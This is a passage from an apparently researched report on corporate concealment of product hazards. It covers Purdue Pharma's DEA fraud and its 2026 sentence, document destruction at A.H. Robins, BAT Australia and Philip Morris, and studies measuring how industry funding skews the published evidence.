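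The fraud concerned the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which polices diversion, the movement of medicines into illegal use. Purdue admitted telling the agency that it had an effective programme against diversion while it kept marketing to more than 100 prescribers whom it had good reason to suspect of diversion. It also counted their prescriptions in the figures it gave the DEA to justify higher manufacturing quotas. The conspiracy began in May 2007, the month Purdue Frederick pleaded guilty.

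Purdue had built a system to find suspicious prescribers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's charging document, the *Information*, sales representatives had to report warning signs such as long queues or patients paying cash. Senior employees reviewed the reports and put the prescribers they found suspicious on a "Region Zero" list, and sales representatives were to stop visiting them.

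The system failed, for example, with one prescriber in Nevada. A pharmacist complained in October 2009 that the prescriber's patients were selling their pills, and another said in June 2010 that colleagues called the prescriber the "Candyman". Purdue put the prescriber on the list in August 2010, but let patients keep using its discount cards. In October 2011 it told representatives to resume their visits. A draft memo cited the "substantial decline" in the prescriber's opioid prescriptions as one justification. From the first complaint until 2018, Purdue visited the prescriber about 371 times, earned more than $4.9 million from the prescriber's OxyContin prescriptions and never alerted the authorities.

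The company also had statistical evidence of abuse. In 2010 it introduced a tablet that was harder to crush, and its own analysis found that prescriptions from prescribers on the Region Zero list fell by two-thirds. Patients who swallow their tablets whole have little reason to stop taking a drug because it is harder to crush. In 2011 Purdue told the DEA that its programme was working.

### What the pleas settle about ignorance

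The 2007 plea established that, from as early as December 1995, some of Purdue's people intended their sales claims to mislead doctors about how addictive OxyContin was. Brownlee went further and told the Senate that the company "knew its claims were false". The plea is much weaker evidence of what Purdue knew about abuse on the street. The agreed statement says only that employees in different parts of the company had received reports of abuse "by March 2000", a month after the date Purdue gives.

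That choice of date let the company keep repeating its account. Purdue promised in its *Non-Prosecution Agreement* with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia not to contradict the agreed statement in public, but it could still say in 2017 that it had learned of unexpected abuse in February 2000.

The record best supports the view that Purdue did not investigate OxyContin's potential for abuse before the launch. Purdue and the FDA both believed that slow release would reduce abuse, but Purdue did not test this. For 1996 to 1999, the memo makes it very hard to believe that executives knew nothing about abuse, but it does not prove they knew it was widespread. They had scattered reports, more each year, and Friedman saw no need for a crisis plan. A company that does not count such reports can truthfully say it does not know how common abuse is. If the executives chose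 not to count for that reason, that was strategic ignorance, but the evidence Meier describes does not establish that they did.

Purdue knew of OxyContin abuse from early 2000 and acknowledged it. It met law enforcement officials, published a ten-point plan in May 2001 and removed the disputed sentence from the label that July. Yet until the end of June 2001, some of its representatives were still telling doctors that OxyContin was less prone to abuse. Neither conviction covers the nearly six years after that June.

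The record supports the conclusion that Purdue knew of OxyContin abuse between 2007 and 2017 while denying that it did. The charging document alleges that Purdue either knew certain prescribers were diverting drugs or was wilfully blind to it, while the Justice Department's summary of the plea uses the milder phrase "good reason to believe". Purdue also admitted to misleading the DEA about what it was doing with the information it had collected, which makes the difference in wording less important.

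### The sentence and settlement of 2026

Purdue entered bankruptcy in 2019 because of the opioid lawsuits, and the bankruptcy delayed its sentencing for more than five years. On 28 April 2026 Judge Madeline Cox Arleo fined the company $3.544 billion and ordered it to forfeit $2 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*. The government had agreed to collect only $225 million, about 4 percent of the total, so that the rest of Purdue's money could go to its other creditors, mainly state and local governments.

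The government charged no individuals in the 2020 case, although the plea agreement did not protect anyone from prosecution. Arleo said the lack of individual charges left her unable to jail anyone, according to Insurance Journal's *Purdue Pharma Receives $5.5B Sentence, Paving Way for Opioid Settlement* (2026). Mulvihill (2026) reports in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* that she called the company's conduct a "purposeful, intentional and sophisticated crime scheme". Steve Miller, who had joined as chairman to guide Purdue through bankruptcy, apologised to victims in court.

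The $7.4 billion bankruptcy settlement took effect on 1 May 2026. Purdue was dissolved as an opioid business, and its operations passed to Knoa Pharma, a new company that does not have to maximise profits. Davis Polk, the law firm that represented Purdue, puts the Sacklers' contribution at up to $6.5–7 billion in *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*. They paid $1.5 billion at once and have 15 years to pay the rest. Up to $865 million will go to individual victims, and those who qualify can expect about $8,000 to $16,000 each.

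The Supreme Court blocked an earlier plan in 2024 because it would have protected the Sacklers from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to give up their claims. Under the new plan, creditors can keep their right to sue the family if they accept a smaller payment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Purdue Pharma's $5.5 Billion Criminal Plea Deal Approved by Judge* (2026).

The 2006 prosecutors did not accuse any Sackler of wrongdoing. In 2020 the government alleged that five members of the family had approved a campaign, starting in 2013, to press the heaviest prescribers for more sales. The family paid $225 million to settle those civil claims. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Global Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations*, the claims remain allegations, with no finding of liability. In a statement in The Washington Times (2020), the family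 said it had settled to direct money to "communities in need, rather than to years of legal proceedings".

The settlement also requires a public archive of tens of millions of documents from the lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Bankruptcy Plan, Sackler Settlement Clear Legal Hurdles* (2025). Documents from 1996 to 1999 could show how many reports of OxyContin abuse reached Purdue's executives and owners, and what they did with those reports.

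## Destroyed documents and court sanctions

The Purdue archive can show what executives knew in the 1990s only if the company kept its papers from those years. A.H. Robins, which sold the Dalkon Shield contraceptive, and the Australian arm of British American Tobacco (BAT) both faced evidence that they had destroyed company documents. Lawyers use the term "spoliation" for destroying or altering evidence relevant to a current or expected lawsuit.

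### What a court can do about missing papers

The mildest sanction is an adverse inference, which lets the judge or jury assume that the missing document would not have helped the party that destroyed it. This often does little for the other side. If a drug company burns a memo about liver damage, the jury may make that assumption, but a patient suing the company still cannot show who wrote the memo, when, or what it said.

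A court can also fine the company or forbid it to call certain witnesses. If the court strikes out the defence, the claimant wins without a trial on fault, and only the amount of damages remains to be decided. A jury that hears about the destruction may award punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company and deter others. Prosecutors can bring charges if someone destroyed evidence to keep it out of court.

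Some American courts also let the injured party sue over the destruction itself. In 1987 the Kansas Supreme Court refused to allow such claims in most circumstances. Luckert notes in *Superior Boiler Works Inc v Kimball* that the court left open how to treat a defendant that destroys evidence for its own advantage.

Once someone has sued, both sides must keep every relevant document. It is harder to decide what a company may destroy before then. Businesses cannot store all their documents for ever, and courts have not required them to. But if the duty began only when a claimant filed suit, a company that expected a suit could destroy the evidence first.

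In *The Duty to Preserve Documents Before Litigation Commences*, Cameron argues that a company's duty to keep documents should begin when it has reason to expect a claim. A lawyer's letter would be enough, and so would a dangerous product and a history of lawsuits, even if the company has never heard of the next claimant. A company with no such history may clear out its files in good faith. Cameron accepts that someone who then sues it unexpectedly may have no remedy if she cannot prove her case without the lost papers.

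### The Dalkon Shield and its string

The Dalkon Shield was an intrauterine device (IUD), a contraceptive that a doctor places in the womb and can leave there for years. It was a crab-shaped piece of plastic less than two centimetres across, with a string that hung through the cervix so that the wearer could check the device was still in place. Allegrucci (1987) tells its history in *Tetuan v. AH Robins Co*, an opinion for the Kansas Supreme Court.

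The Shield's string had 200 to 400 filaments inside an open-ended nylon sheath, while other IUDs had a single-filament string. Fluid could climb between the filaments, as oil climbs a lamp wick, and carry bacteria from the vagina into the womb. Mucus in the cervix normally kills such bacteria, but the sheath protected the ones inside the string.

Robins bought the rights to the Shield on 12 June 1970 and began selling it nationally the following January. The company had never worked on contraception and did not test the device before selling it, as the law did not then require testing. It advertised a pregnancy rate of 1.1 percent a year, a figure from an article in which Hugh Davis, one of the inventors, had not mentioned his financial interest. Three days before the purchase, Fred Clark, a Robins doctor, had visited Davis and written down data that implied a rate of at least 5.3 percent.

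A Robins memo of 29 June 1970 mentioned the string's "wicking" tendency. A year later Wayne Crowder, a quality control supervisor at the subsidiary that assembled the Shield, put one end of a string in a beaker of water. Several hours later he could squeeze water out of the other end. He used a cigarette lighter to show his managers that melting the ends would seal them, but the subsidiary's president said this would cost too much.

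In 1973 someone asked Robins to consider paying for a study of the Shield. Ellen Preston, a company doctor, replied that she was "not very amenable" to spending much on data "anticipated to be unfavorable". Syngenta also put its reason for avoiding research in writing.

By then doctors were reporting septic abortions (miscarriages in which the womb becomes infected). Robins's file eventually held 250 such reports for the Shield and 39 for other IUDs. Those totals may exaggerate the difference in risk, because by September 1972 four out of five doctors who fitted IUDs were using the Shield. Better evidence comes from a 1976 government study, which found that the risk of pelvic infection was three times as high with the Shield as with other IUDs.

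Robins suspended American sales in June 1974 at the FDA's request but kept selling the device abroad. It maintained that the Shield was safe and effective when properly used, and at trial it cited studies that found no link with pelvic infection. The Kansas court noted that Robins had partly funded these studies and that substantial evidence cast doubt on their quality.

### The papers in the furnace

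Roger Tuttle, a company lawyer, had run Robins's defence of the early Dalkon Shield lawsuits. On 30 July 1984 a lawyer for injured women asked him under oath whether Robins had ever destroyed documents about the device. Tuttle said yes, though other witnesses had always said no. The Los Angeles Times' *The Right Question* describes his testimony and the company's reply.

According to Tuttle, the trouble began when Connie Deemer's lawyer found Clark's memo among papers that Robins had handed over. On 2 February 1975, four days before the jury decided her case, the general counsel, William Forrest, told Tuttle to have the papers about the string destroyed. Tuttle passed on the order, and three employees burned hundreds of documents in a furnace normally used for contaminated products. Tuttle secretly kept 13 of the most sensitive ones and brought them with him in 1984.

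Robins called the story false. Forrest and everyone else Tuttle had implicated denied it under oath. The company said Tuttle held a grudge because it had made him a scapegoat for losing Deemer's case. It also pointed out that he was at a trial in Texas for part of the week in question. It argued that he had written his note about the burning after he left Robins, because the note was on a Robins notepad with the logo cut off, the kind he used in his next job. Tuttle replied that he had been in Richmond for the rest of that week and had never claimed to have watched the burning.

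Two lawyers appointed by a federal court to search Robins's files found evidence that supported Tuttle's account. One of his 13 documents was a June 1970 memo about concerns over the copper in the device. Its markings indicated that Robins should have had at least three copies, but only Tuttle had one. In May 1985 Frank Theis, the federal judge who had overseen the nationwide cases for almost ten years, ruled that the evidence of fraud was enough to lift legal privilege under the crime-fraud exception. Neither he nor the two lawyers made a final finding that the burning took place.

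Tuttle told the newspaper that the burning was "not illegal", because no court had then ordered Robins to keep the documents. This defence is weak, since Deemer's trial was still going on and other women had already sued. But most of the women who eventually sued did so after the burning.

### Judge Lord's rebuke and the award to Loretta Tetuan

Tuttle came forward partly because of Miles Lord, the chief federal judge in Minnesota. Lord took over about 21 Dalkon Shield cases in December 1983. He ordered Robins to preserve its documents and produce tens of thousands that no court had seen.

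On 29 February 1984 three Robins officers, including Forrest, came to Judge Lord's court to sign a settlement in which Robins promised to preserve and produce documents in other women's cases. Lord read them a speech in which he accused them of "corporate irresponsibility at its meanest" and told them to beg forgiveness. He also wrote "So Ordered" on the settlement, which meant a court could have punished Robins for contempt if it broke its promise.

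Lay, Bright and Arnold (1984), in *Karen Gardiner and Bruce Gardiner, Appellees, v. A.h. Robins Company, Inc*, reversed Judge Miles Lord on both points. Lord had held no trial or hearing on the evidence, and the Robins officers did not know he was going to condemn them. "A court must hear before it condemns," the appeal judges wrote, and they removed Lord's speech from the record without deciding whether it was true. His preservation order survived because another judge had agreed to take it over. Robins also filed misconduct charges against Lord, which the appeals court dismissed, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Roberta Walburn on Miles Lord the Maverick Judge*.

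Robins said that it had acted responsibly. In a statement in the Pink Sheet, it noted that in 1980 it had written to about 200,000 doctors, clinics and agencies recommending removal of the device.

The appeal judges were right about the procedure, but Lord's speech had already helped persuade Tuttle to testify. Tuttle had been unwilling until a lawyer sent him the transcript, and he agreed within weeks of the speech.

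Loretta Tetuan was one of the first women to benefit when jurors began to hear Tuttle's testimony. Her doctor had fitted her with a Dalkon Shield in 1971. In 1979 she developed a pelvic infection that antibiotics did not cure, and the next year, when she was 28, a surgeon removed her womb, Fallopian tubes and ovaries. Her lawyer showed the jury enlarged pages of the testimony. In May 1985 the jury awarded her $1.7 million in compensation and $7.5 million in punitive damages, and the Kansas Supreme Court upheld both sums in 1987.

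Ten years earlier, a Kansas jury that did not know about the burned documents had awarded Connie Deemer $75,000 in punitive damages, a hundredth of Tetuan's. The burning can explain only part of that difference, because Tetuan's jury also had evidence that Robins had misled doctors for years and had dropped or concealed studies with bad results. The Kansas court cited all of this, along with the "hundreds of documents" burned in the furnace, when it upheld Tetuan's award.

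By the summer of 1985 women were filing an average of 371 lawsuits a month, and in August Robins filed for bankruptcy protection. The Los Angeles Times concluded that Tuttle's testimony had played a role in this.

### British American Tobacco's document retention policy

BAT's Australian company destroyed its documents in a gap between lawsuits. *McCabe v British American Tobacco and its aftermath* (Liberman and Flintoff, 2019) gives the fullest account, though it was written for Cancer Council Victoria, which opposes the industry. From 1985 the company had a "document retention policy", which set out when staff should destroy papers. From November 1990 at least one Australian smoker's case was always open, and the company issued "hold orders" that suspended the destruction. In March 1998 the last open case ended and the company lifted the hold.

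That case, brought by Phyllis Cremona, had cost the company about A$2 million in discovery alone. Cameron explains in *Hired Guns and Smoking Guns* that the company's lawyers had copied some 30,000 documents into a database, summarised most of them and listed 11,600 as relevant. They had also scored the documents from one to five for the damage each could do, with five meaning a "knockout blow". Cremona's lawyers asked to see only 200. After the case ended, the company destroyed most of the documents, the database, the summaries and the scores.

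Rolah McCabe sued in October 2001. She was 51, had smoked since she was 12 and was dying of lung cancer. The company said in its defence that it had known nothing about lung cancer or the difficulty of quitting that the public did not know, so the most important documents were those recording what it knew. The Center for Public Integrity reports that her lawyers received 844 documents, of which 788 were advertisements.

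The company told Justice Geoffrey Eames of the Supreme Court of Victoria that it had not expected more lawsuits. It added that, even if it had, it was free to destroy its own papers and the worst it could face was an adverse inference. Eames rejected both arguments. In 1993 or 1994 the company had urged legal aid authorities not to pay for smokers' lawsuits, which made little sense unless it expected some. He also relied on a 1977 American ruling that discovery would lose its meaning if courts could not punish a party for deliberately destroying papers before being ordered to produce them.

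Eames found that the policy was a way to destroy damaging documents under the pretence of innocent housekeeping. The company, he found, had also misled the court about what had happened to the documents, and had arranged for third parties to hold other documents so that it could say they were not in its control. On 22 March 2002 he struck out the defence. A jury then awarded McCabe A$687,560 plus interest and costs. She had given up any claim to punitive damages so that the court could decide the case while she was alive.

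McCabe died that October. On 6 December the state's Court of Appeal reversed Eames's ruling and ordered a new trial, and her family had to repay the money (Chillingworth, *The fight goes on*). The appeal judges agreed that the company had not complied with discovery, but they did not think this justified striking out its defence. They also rejected several of Eames's findings about the purpose of the policy. They thought Cremona's case had shown how expensive discovery was, and they were not surprised that the company wanted to avoid repeating it.

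That explanation fits the paper files better than the database. The company had already paid to copy, summarise and sort the documents, so keeping the discs would have made the next case cheaper. By the time of the appeal, nobody disputed that the company could still expect lawsuits like McCabe's in March 1998.

In 2003 the High Court, Australia's highest, refused a request from McCabe's daughter to hear the case. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Cowell v. British American Tobacco Australia Services Ltd*, the judges did not endorse the Court of Appeal's approach. They said the case would not properly raise the question, because McCabe's lawyers had never argued at trial that the destruction was criminal.

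### Two tests for the same destruction

Eames asked whether the destruction had made a fair trial impossible, but the Court of Appeal asked whether the company had attempted to pervert the course of justice or had committed contempt of court. If it had done neither, a judge could only draw an adverse inference about papers destroyed before the suit. A claimant would have to prove the attempt only on the balance of probabilities, as in other civil cases.

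The first row of the table describes what happened to McCabe. Each of the other rows changes the facts to show where the tests differ.

| Facts | Eames's test | Court of Appeal's test |
|---|---|---|
| The destruction of March 1998, as McCabe's lawyers argued it | Company loses its defence | Company keeps its defence, because nobody alleged a crime or contempt |
| The claimant alleges and proves that the company meant to defeat future smokers | Loses its defence | Can lose its defence |
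| The company only wanted to save money, but no fair trial is possible | Can lose its defence | Keeps its defence |
| The company meant to defeat future smokers, but copies turn up elsewhere and a fair trial is possible | Keeps its defence | Can still lose its defence |

The last row follows from Australian criminal law, under which an attempt to pervert the course of justice is a crime even if it fails. Cameron and Liberman (2003), in *Destruction of Documents Before Proceedings Commence*, think this shows the flaw in the appeal judges' test. In their view, a civil court's job is to settle the dispute fairly, so it should consider how the loss of the documents affected the claimant's case and leave punishment to the criminal courts.

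The company's lawyer, Allan Myers, argued that businesses should not have to keep papers "just because it is contemplated or even expected that there might be litigation", according to the Third World Network. If a test that looked only at the effect of destroying documents were taken literally, a company could lose its defence even if it had discarded them in good faith. Eames did not have to address this problem because he had found that the company acted deliberately.

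A test based on the company's purpose also has a weakness, because the claimant has to prove why the company destroyed its papers, and the company may have destroyed that evidence too.

The Court of Appeal's best point was that striking out the whole defence was disproportionate. Eames had relieved McCabe of proving even that she smoked this company's cigarettes, an issue unrelated to the missing papers. But the appeal judges did not say what a smaller remedy would have been. An English court soon followed their test in a case against the magazine *Hello!*, according to i-law.

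### The evidence that came out later

In July 2003 Frederick Gulson, who had been company secretary and lawyer at BAT's Australian predecessor in 1989 and 1990, supported Eames's view of the policy. He swore that it was meant to remove sensitive documents "under the guise of an innocent housekeeping arrangement". He repeated this at the American racketeering trial, where Judge Kessler believed him. Gulson had left the company years before managers lifted the last hold in March 1998, so his evidence is about the policy's purpose, not their reasons for lifting the hold.

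Clayton Utz (2002), the law firm that had advised the company, welcomed the reversal in a statement quoting the appeal judges' view that its lawyers had only reviewed the policy and explained its legal consequences. In 2006, however, newspapers published parts of the firm's internal inquiry, which had found serious professional misconduct by two partners in the handling of McCabe's case and described evidence from one of them as "potentially perjurious". Victoria's attorney general passed the papers to prosecutors.

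BAT went to court to stop the newspapers and McCabe's lawyers from using the leaked inquiry, claiming legal privilege. McCabe's family wanted to reopen the case, arguing that the company had in effect won its appeal by fraud. Justinian reports that BAT was seeking about $2 million in costs from the estate. Then a judge ordered a trial and told the defendants to hand over documents, including the law firm's. BAT settled in March 2011 on confidential terms.

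It had also settled a case in which another company, Brambles, accused it of intentionally destroying evidence, Crikey reported. In a preliminary ruling in 2006, before the settlement, Judge Curtis of the New South Wales Dust Diseases Tribunal accepted Gulson's evidence and found that the company had adopted its policy for a fraudulent purpose. Because the case settled, no full trial tested that finding.

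### Victoria's laws of 2006

Victoria's government had meanwhile asked Sallmann, a law professor, to review the problem. His 2004 report, *Document Destruction and Civil Litigation in Victoria*, recommended that judges have much the same powers over documents destroyed before a lawsuit as over those destroyed during one. It also proposed a new crime and a rule for lawyers who advise on destroying documents. The state passed two laws on the subject in 2006.

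The first makes it a crime to destroy or conceal a document to keep it out of a legal proceeding, if the person knows the document is reasonably likely to be needed there. It applies even if nobody has sued yet. An individual faces up to five years in prison. A company can be guilty if its culture tacitly allowed the destruction, regardless of its written policy. Sinclair's *Victoria* put the maximum fine for a company at A$314,430 in 2010, less than half of what the jury had awarded McCabe.

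The second law applies to civil cases and does not require proof of a crime. If a document is unavailable, no copy exists and the loss is likely to cause unfairness, a judge can make whatever order fairness requires. The judge can draw an inference against the company, presume a disputed fact to be true unless the company disproves it, or strike out all or part of the defence. In a case like McCabe's, the judge could presume that the company knew nicotine was addictive and still require the claimant to prove that she smoked its cigarettes.

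This is close to Eames's test, and its remedies address the Court of Appeal's objection about proportion. IDM's *Reasonable Expectations* explains that the civil law covers documents destroyed earlier, but only in lawsuits that began on or after 1 September 2006, so McCabe's family could not use it.

Sinclair reports that the criminal law alarmed businesses and public agencies. It does not define "reasonably likely" or set a minimum period for keeping documents, and some organisations wondered whether they could ever throw anything away. The intent requirement should protect them, since a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that they meant to keep the document out of court. Sallmann had wanted the crime to cover highly negligent destruction as well.

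### The deleted emails at Philip Morris

Philip Morris deleted emails after the United States government sued it, so the court did not need a special test. In 1999 Judge Kessler ordered the tobacco companies in the racketeering case to preserve their records. Philip Morris kept deleting emails for at least two years, including those of eleven employees in some of its most senior posts.

On 21 July 2004 she fined the company and its parent, Altria, $2.75 million and barred them from calling the employees as witnesses. *Judge Fines Philip Morris $2.75 Million for E-Mail Destruction* (Corr, 2004), a statement by the head of an anti-smoking group, reports that she found "reckless disregard" and "gross indifference". Neither phrase means that the company deleted the emails to hide something. Because of the order, she could punish the company for carelessness, whereas McCabe would have had to prove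 an attempt to pervert the course of justice.

### Penalties and the liability they might have replaced

The sanctions look small beside the claims that the companies were facing:

| Company | Sanction | Claims at stake |
|---|---|---|
| A.H. Robins | $7.5 million in punitive damages, partly for the burning | About 7,000 settlements averaging $30,000 (some $210 million), and 371 new lawsuits a month by 1985 |
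| BAT's Australian company | Loss of its defence and A$687,560 plus interest and costs, all reversed | Claims by McCabe and any later smoker |
| Philip Morris and Altria | $2.75 million and eleven barred witnesses | A government claim for more than $280 billion |

Destroying documents saved a company money only if these amounts were smaller than the extra money claimants would have won with the papers. Nobody can calculate that extra money without knowing what the papers contained.

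Lawyers for the injured women argued that Robins had settled for less because it withheld so much. If full disclosure would have added a hypothetical $10,000 to each of the 7,000 settlements, Robins saved $70 million, more than nine times the punitive award to Tetuan. The true figure could be much lower, because many of the damaging memos came out anyway, and evidence of what a company knew does not prove that its product made a particular woman ill. Clark's memo, for example, was about pregnancy rates and contained no evidence about the cause of anyone's infection.

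How much destroying documents hurts the companies is just as uncertain. After 1984, lawyers could use Tuttle's testimony in one trial after another, so the burning may have hurt Robins far more than the papers would have. They had this evidence only because Tuttle talked and had kept some of the documents. If a company destroys its papers and nobody talks, it isn't penalized and its case is left out of the comparison.

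BAT's Australian lawyers had once scored the Cremona documents for the damage each could do, which is the kind of estimate an outsider would need. Eames remarked that it would be interesting to know how many documents had scored five, but the company had also destroyed the scores.

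## How far industry control changes the published evidence

Internal documents show what particular companies did with their research, but not how much this changed the evidence that doctors and regulators read. To measure that, researchers compare industry-funded studies with other studies, or compare the published results with the complete set where one exists. Most of this work is about whether products are effective, and much less is about their hazards, because trials of effectiveness are numerous and easy to compare.

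### Reviews of passive smoking and studies of meat

Review articles can reveal influence because reviewers of the same subject have much the same studies to draw on. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covered 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with ten of the other 75. Barnes and Bero also scored the articles' quality, but the authors' affiliation was the only characteristic that predicted the conclusion.

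The BMJ news report *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* said the industry's authors were "88 times more likely" to call passive smoking harmless. That figure is an odds ratio, which grows very large when nearly everyone in one group agrees. The industry's authors were about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion, since 94 percent of them did, compared with 13 percent of other authors.

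Three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding, so readers could not easily discount them. The comparison does not show that funding changed any reviewer's views. The lawyers who chose CTR's special projects looked for scientists who already doubted the case against smoking, and choosing reviewers the same way would produce the same statistics.

Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues found a similar gap in research on meat and health. In *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (May 2026), they classified the conclusions of 500 studies before they knew who had paid for the work. Of the 78 studies with declared industry ties, 54 (69 percent) reached a conclusion favourable to meat, compared with 28 of the 323 without ties (9 percent). After they adjusted for study design and quality, the odds of a favourable conclusion were still 16 times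 as high for studies with industry ties.

These studies addressed different questions, whereas the passive smoking reviews all addressed the same one. The studies with industry ties included more experiments, and an experiment lasting a few weeks cannot detect cancer, so some of the gap may come from what each group chose to measure. Teimouri and colleagues also had to rely on declared ties. They could not tell whether another 99 studies had industry ties, and 23 percent of those were favourable, which suggests that some had undeclared industry support.

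### Antidepressant trials in the FDA's files

Comparing published studies by funder cannot reveal results that were never published. With drugs, researchers can often find those results in the FDA's files, because a company that wants approval must report all its mid- and late-stage trials, including the failures. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), a team led by the psychiatrist Erick Turner matched the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, covering 12,564 patients, with journal articles.

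| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 94 percent of the trials appeared to have succeeded, but the true share was 51 percent. This is publication bias, in which a study's result affects whether and how it is published.

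The drugs worked better than placebo on average, but by less than the published results suggested. Turner's team measured the benefit as the difference between drug and placebo divided by the spread in patients' scores. It was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the published figure was about a third higher. The study could not show who was responsible. Companies may not have submitted the negative trials, or journals may have rejected them.

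Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise for four antidepressants approved from 2008 to 2013. They found that all 15 positive trials had been published as positive. Of the 15 other trials, seven (47 percent) had been published as not positive, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs on a slightly revised count. Six were unpublished. The manufacturer had combined the other two in one article that used a different method of handling dropouts and reported a significant benefit.

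The inflation fell by half, from 0.10 to 0.05, and disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. The researchers think new rules on registering trials and reporting results probably helped. But five of the six unpublished trials were of one drug, vilazodone, so one company's decisions account for much of the bias that remained.

A published trial can also mislead. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* follows 105 antidepressant trials, including Turner's original 74. The FDA considered 52 of them negative or questionable, and journals published 25 of these. Ten of the 25 appeared positive in print because the authors left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one. In another five, the authors called the treatment effective in the abstract despite the result. In most of the other ten, they also played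 down the failure. Only four of the 77 published trials plainly reported that the treatment had not worked better than placebo.

### Sponsored and independent drug trials

Antidepressants may be unusual, because their benefits are modest and their trials often fail. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, covers drugs and medical devices in general. Its latest version, published in 2017, combines 75 papers that compared sponsored and independent studies.

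Sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 27 percent more often than independent ones, and favourable conclusions 34 percent more often. If 60 percent of independent studies reached favourable conclusions, about 80 percent of sponsored studies would. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for people planning trials, still relies on the 34 percent figure.

The review contains very little evidence on harms. Only four papers compared how often sponsored and independent studies reported favourable results on safety. Their combined ratio was 1.37, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies could be anywhere from a third less likely to nearly three times as likely to make a product look safe. Turner's comparisons of antidepressant studies don't settle the question, because they were also about benefits.

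The figures on effectiveness have an innocent explanation too, which is that a company may pay mainly for trials of drugs it has reason to think will work. Researchers test this by comparing trials that addressed the same question but had different funders. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight sets of such comparisons, covering 2,725 trials. Overall, the commercially funded trials did not show significantly larger benefits. But where the funder was likely to have influenced the design, conduct, analysis or reporting, the trials exaggerated the benefit by about 12 percent.

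A larger project by an overlapping team, the COMFIT study, has data on 4,936 trials. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, gives a preliminary estimate from about a fifth of the data: an exaggeration of 10 percent for commercial funding in general. If that figure holds, the effect is real but much smaller than the gaps in the studies of passive smoking and meat. A funder's interests may matter most where authors have the most room for judgement, as when they sum up a whole literature.

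Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found a larger effect by comparing trials that tested the same pairs of psychiatric drugs but had different funders. Wyeth, for instance, paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one of three trials with other funders. Across all the antidepressants and antipsychotics she studied, a drug looked 49 percent more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

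Sponsored trials resembled the others in length, dose, size and patients, so the design features Oostrom could observe did not explain the gap. When she added unpublished trials, most of the gap disappeared. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. She also found that companies do test better drugs and choose weaker rivals for comparison, so simple comparisons of sponsored and independent trials mix several effects.

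### How a firm can mislead without faking anything

Oostrom's and Turner's findings suggest that choosing which results people see matters more than tampering with the results. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a mathematical model to work out how far this kind of selection could mislead the public.

In the model, an established option succeeds half the time. A new one succeeds 55 percent of the time, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Those who favour it test it repeatedly, share their results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing evidence. Policy makers run no tests and hear from only some of the scientists. A propagandist sees all the results and shows the policy makers only those that make the new option look worse. In many runs, the scientists became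 more than 99 percent sure that the new option was better, while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was worse.

The same arithmetic applies to a hazard. Suppose a product raises the share of people who get a headache from 50 to 55 percent. Scientists run 100 studies of ten people each, and 550 of the 1,000 people get headaches. By chance, about 26 of the studies will have four headaches or fewer. If the company circulates only those, readers see about 91 headaches among 260 people, or 35 percent, which is below the usual 50 percent, so the product seems to prevent headaches.

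Now suppose the reader starts out undecided between a rate of 55 percent and one of 45 percent. A study with *k* headaches among *n* people should multiply the odds that the product is harmful by

(0.55 / 0.45)^(2*k* − *n*).

A study that finds headaches in four of ten people multiplies the odds that the product is harmful by about 0.67. One such study lowers a reader's estimate of the probability of harm from 50 to 40 percent, five lower it to 12 percent, and ten lower it to below 2 percent. If the reader had seen all 100 studies, the odds would have been about 500 million to one that the product is harmful.

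Few readers depend entirely on the company for evidence. The last column of the table is for a reader who gets all the convenient results from the company and finds some of the studies independently. It shows the share of all studies the reader must find independently for the evidence to favour the correct conclusion on average.

| People in each study | Studies showing a rate below 50% | Average rate in those studies | Share the reader must find independently |
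|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 35% | 79% |
| 100 | 13% | 47% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 49.5% | Almost none |

The 79 percent comes from comparing the number of people with headaches to the number without. In an average ten-person study, 5.5 people have headaches and 4.5 don't, a balance of one in favour of harm. The convenient studies, about a quarter of the total, have an average balance of three the other way. That comes to 0.79 for every study done, so a reader has to find 79 percent of all the studies to offset it. Like the main version of the model, this counts a result twice if it reaches the reader by both routes. A reader who notices the duplicates needs to find only 44 percent.

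Large studies are therefore a good protection, because they produce few flukes for a company to use. More scientists may not help if policy makers can follow only a fixed number of them, because the others give the propagandist more flukes to choose from. A long debate can also make things worse by giving the propagandist more time.

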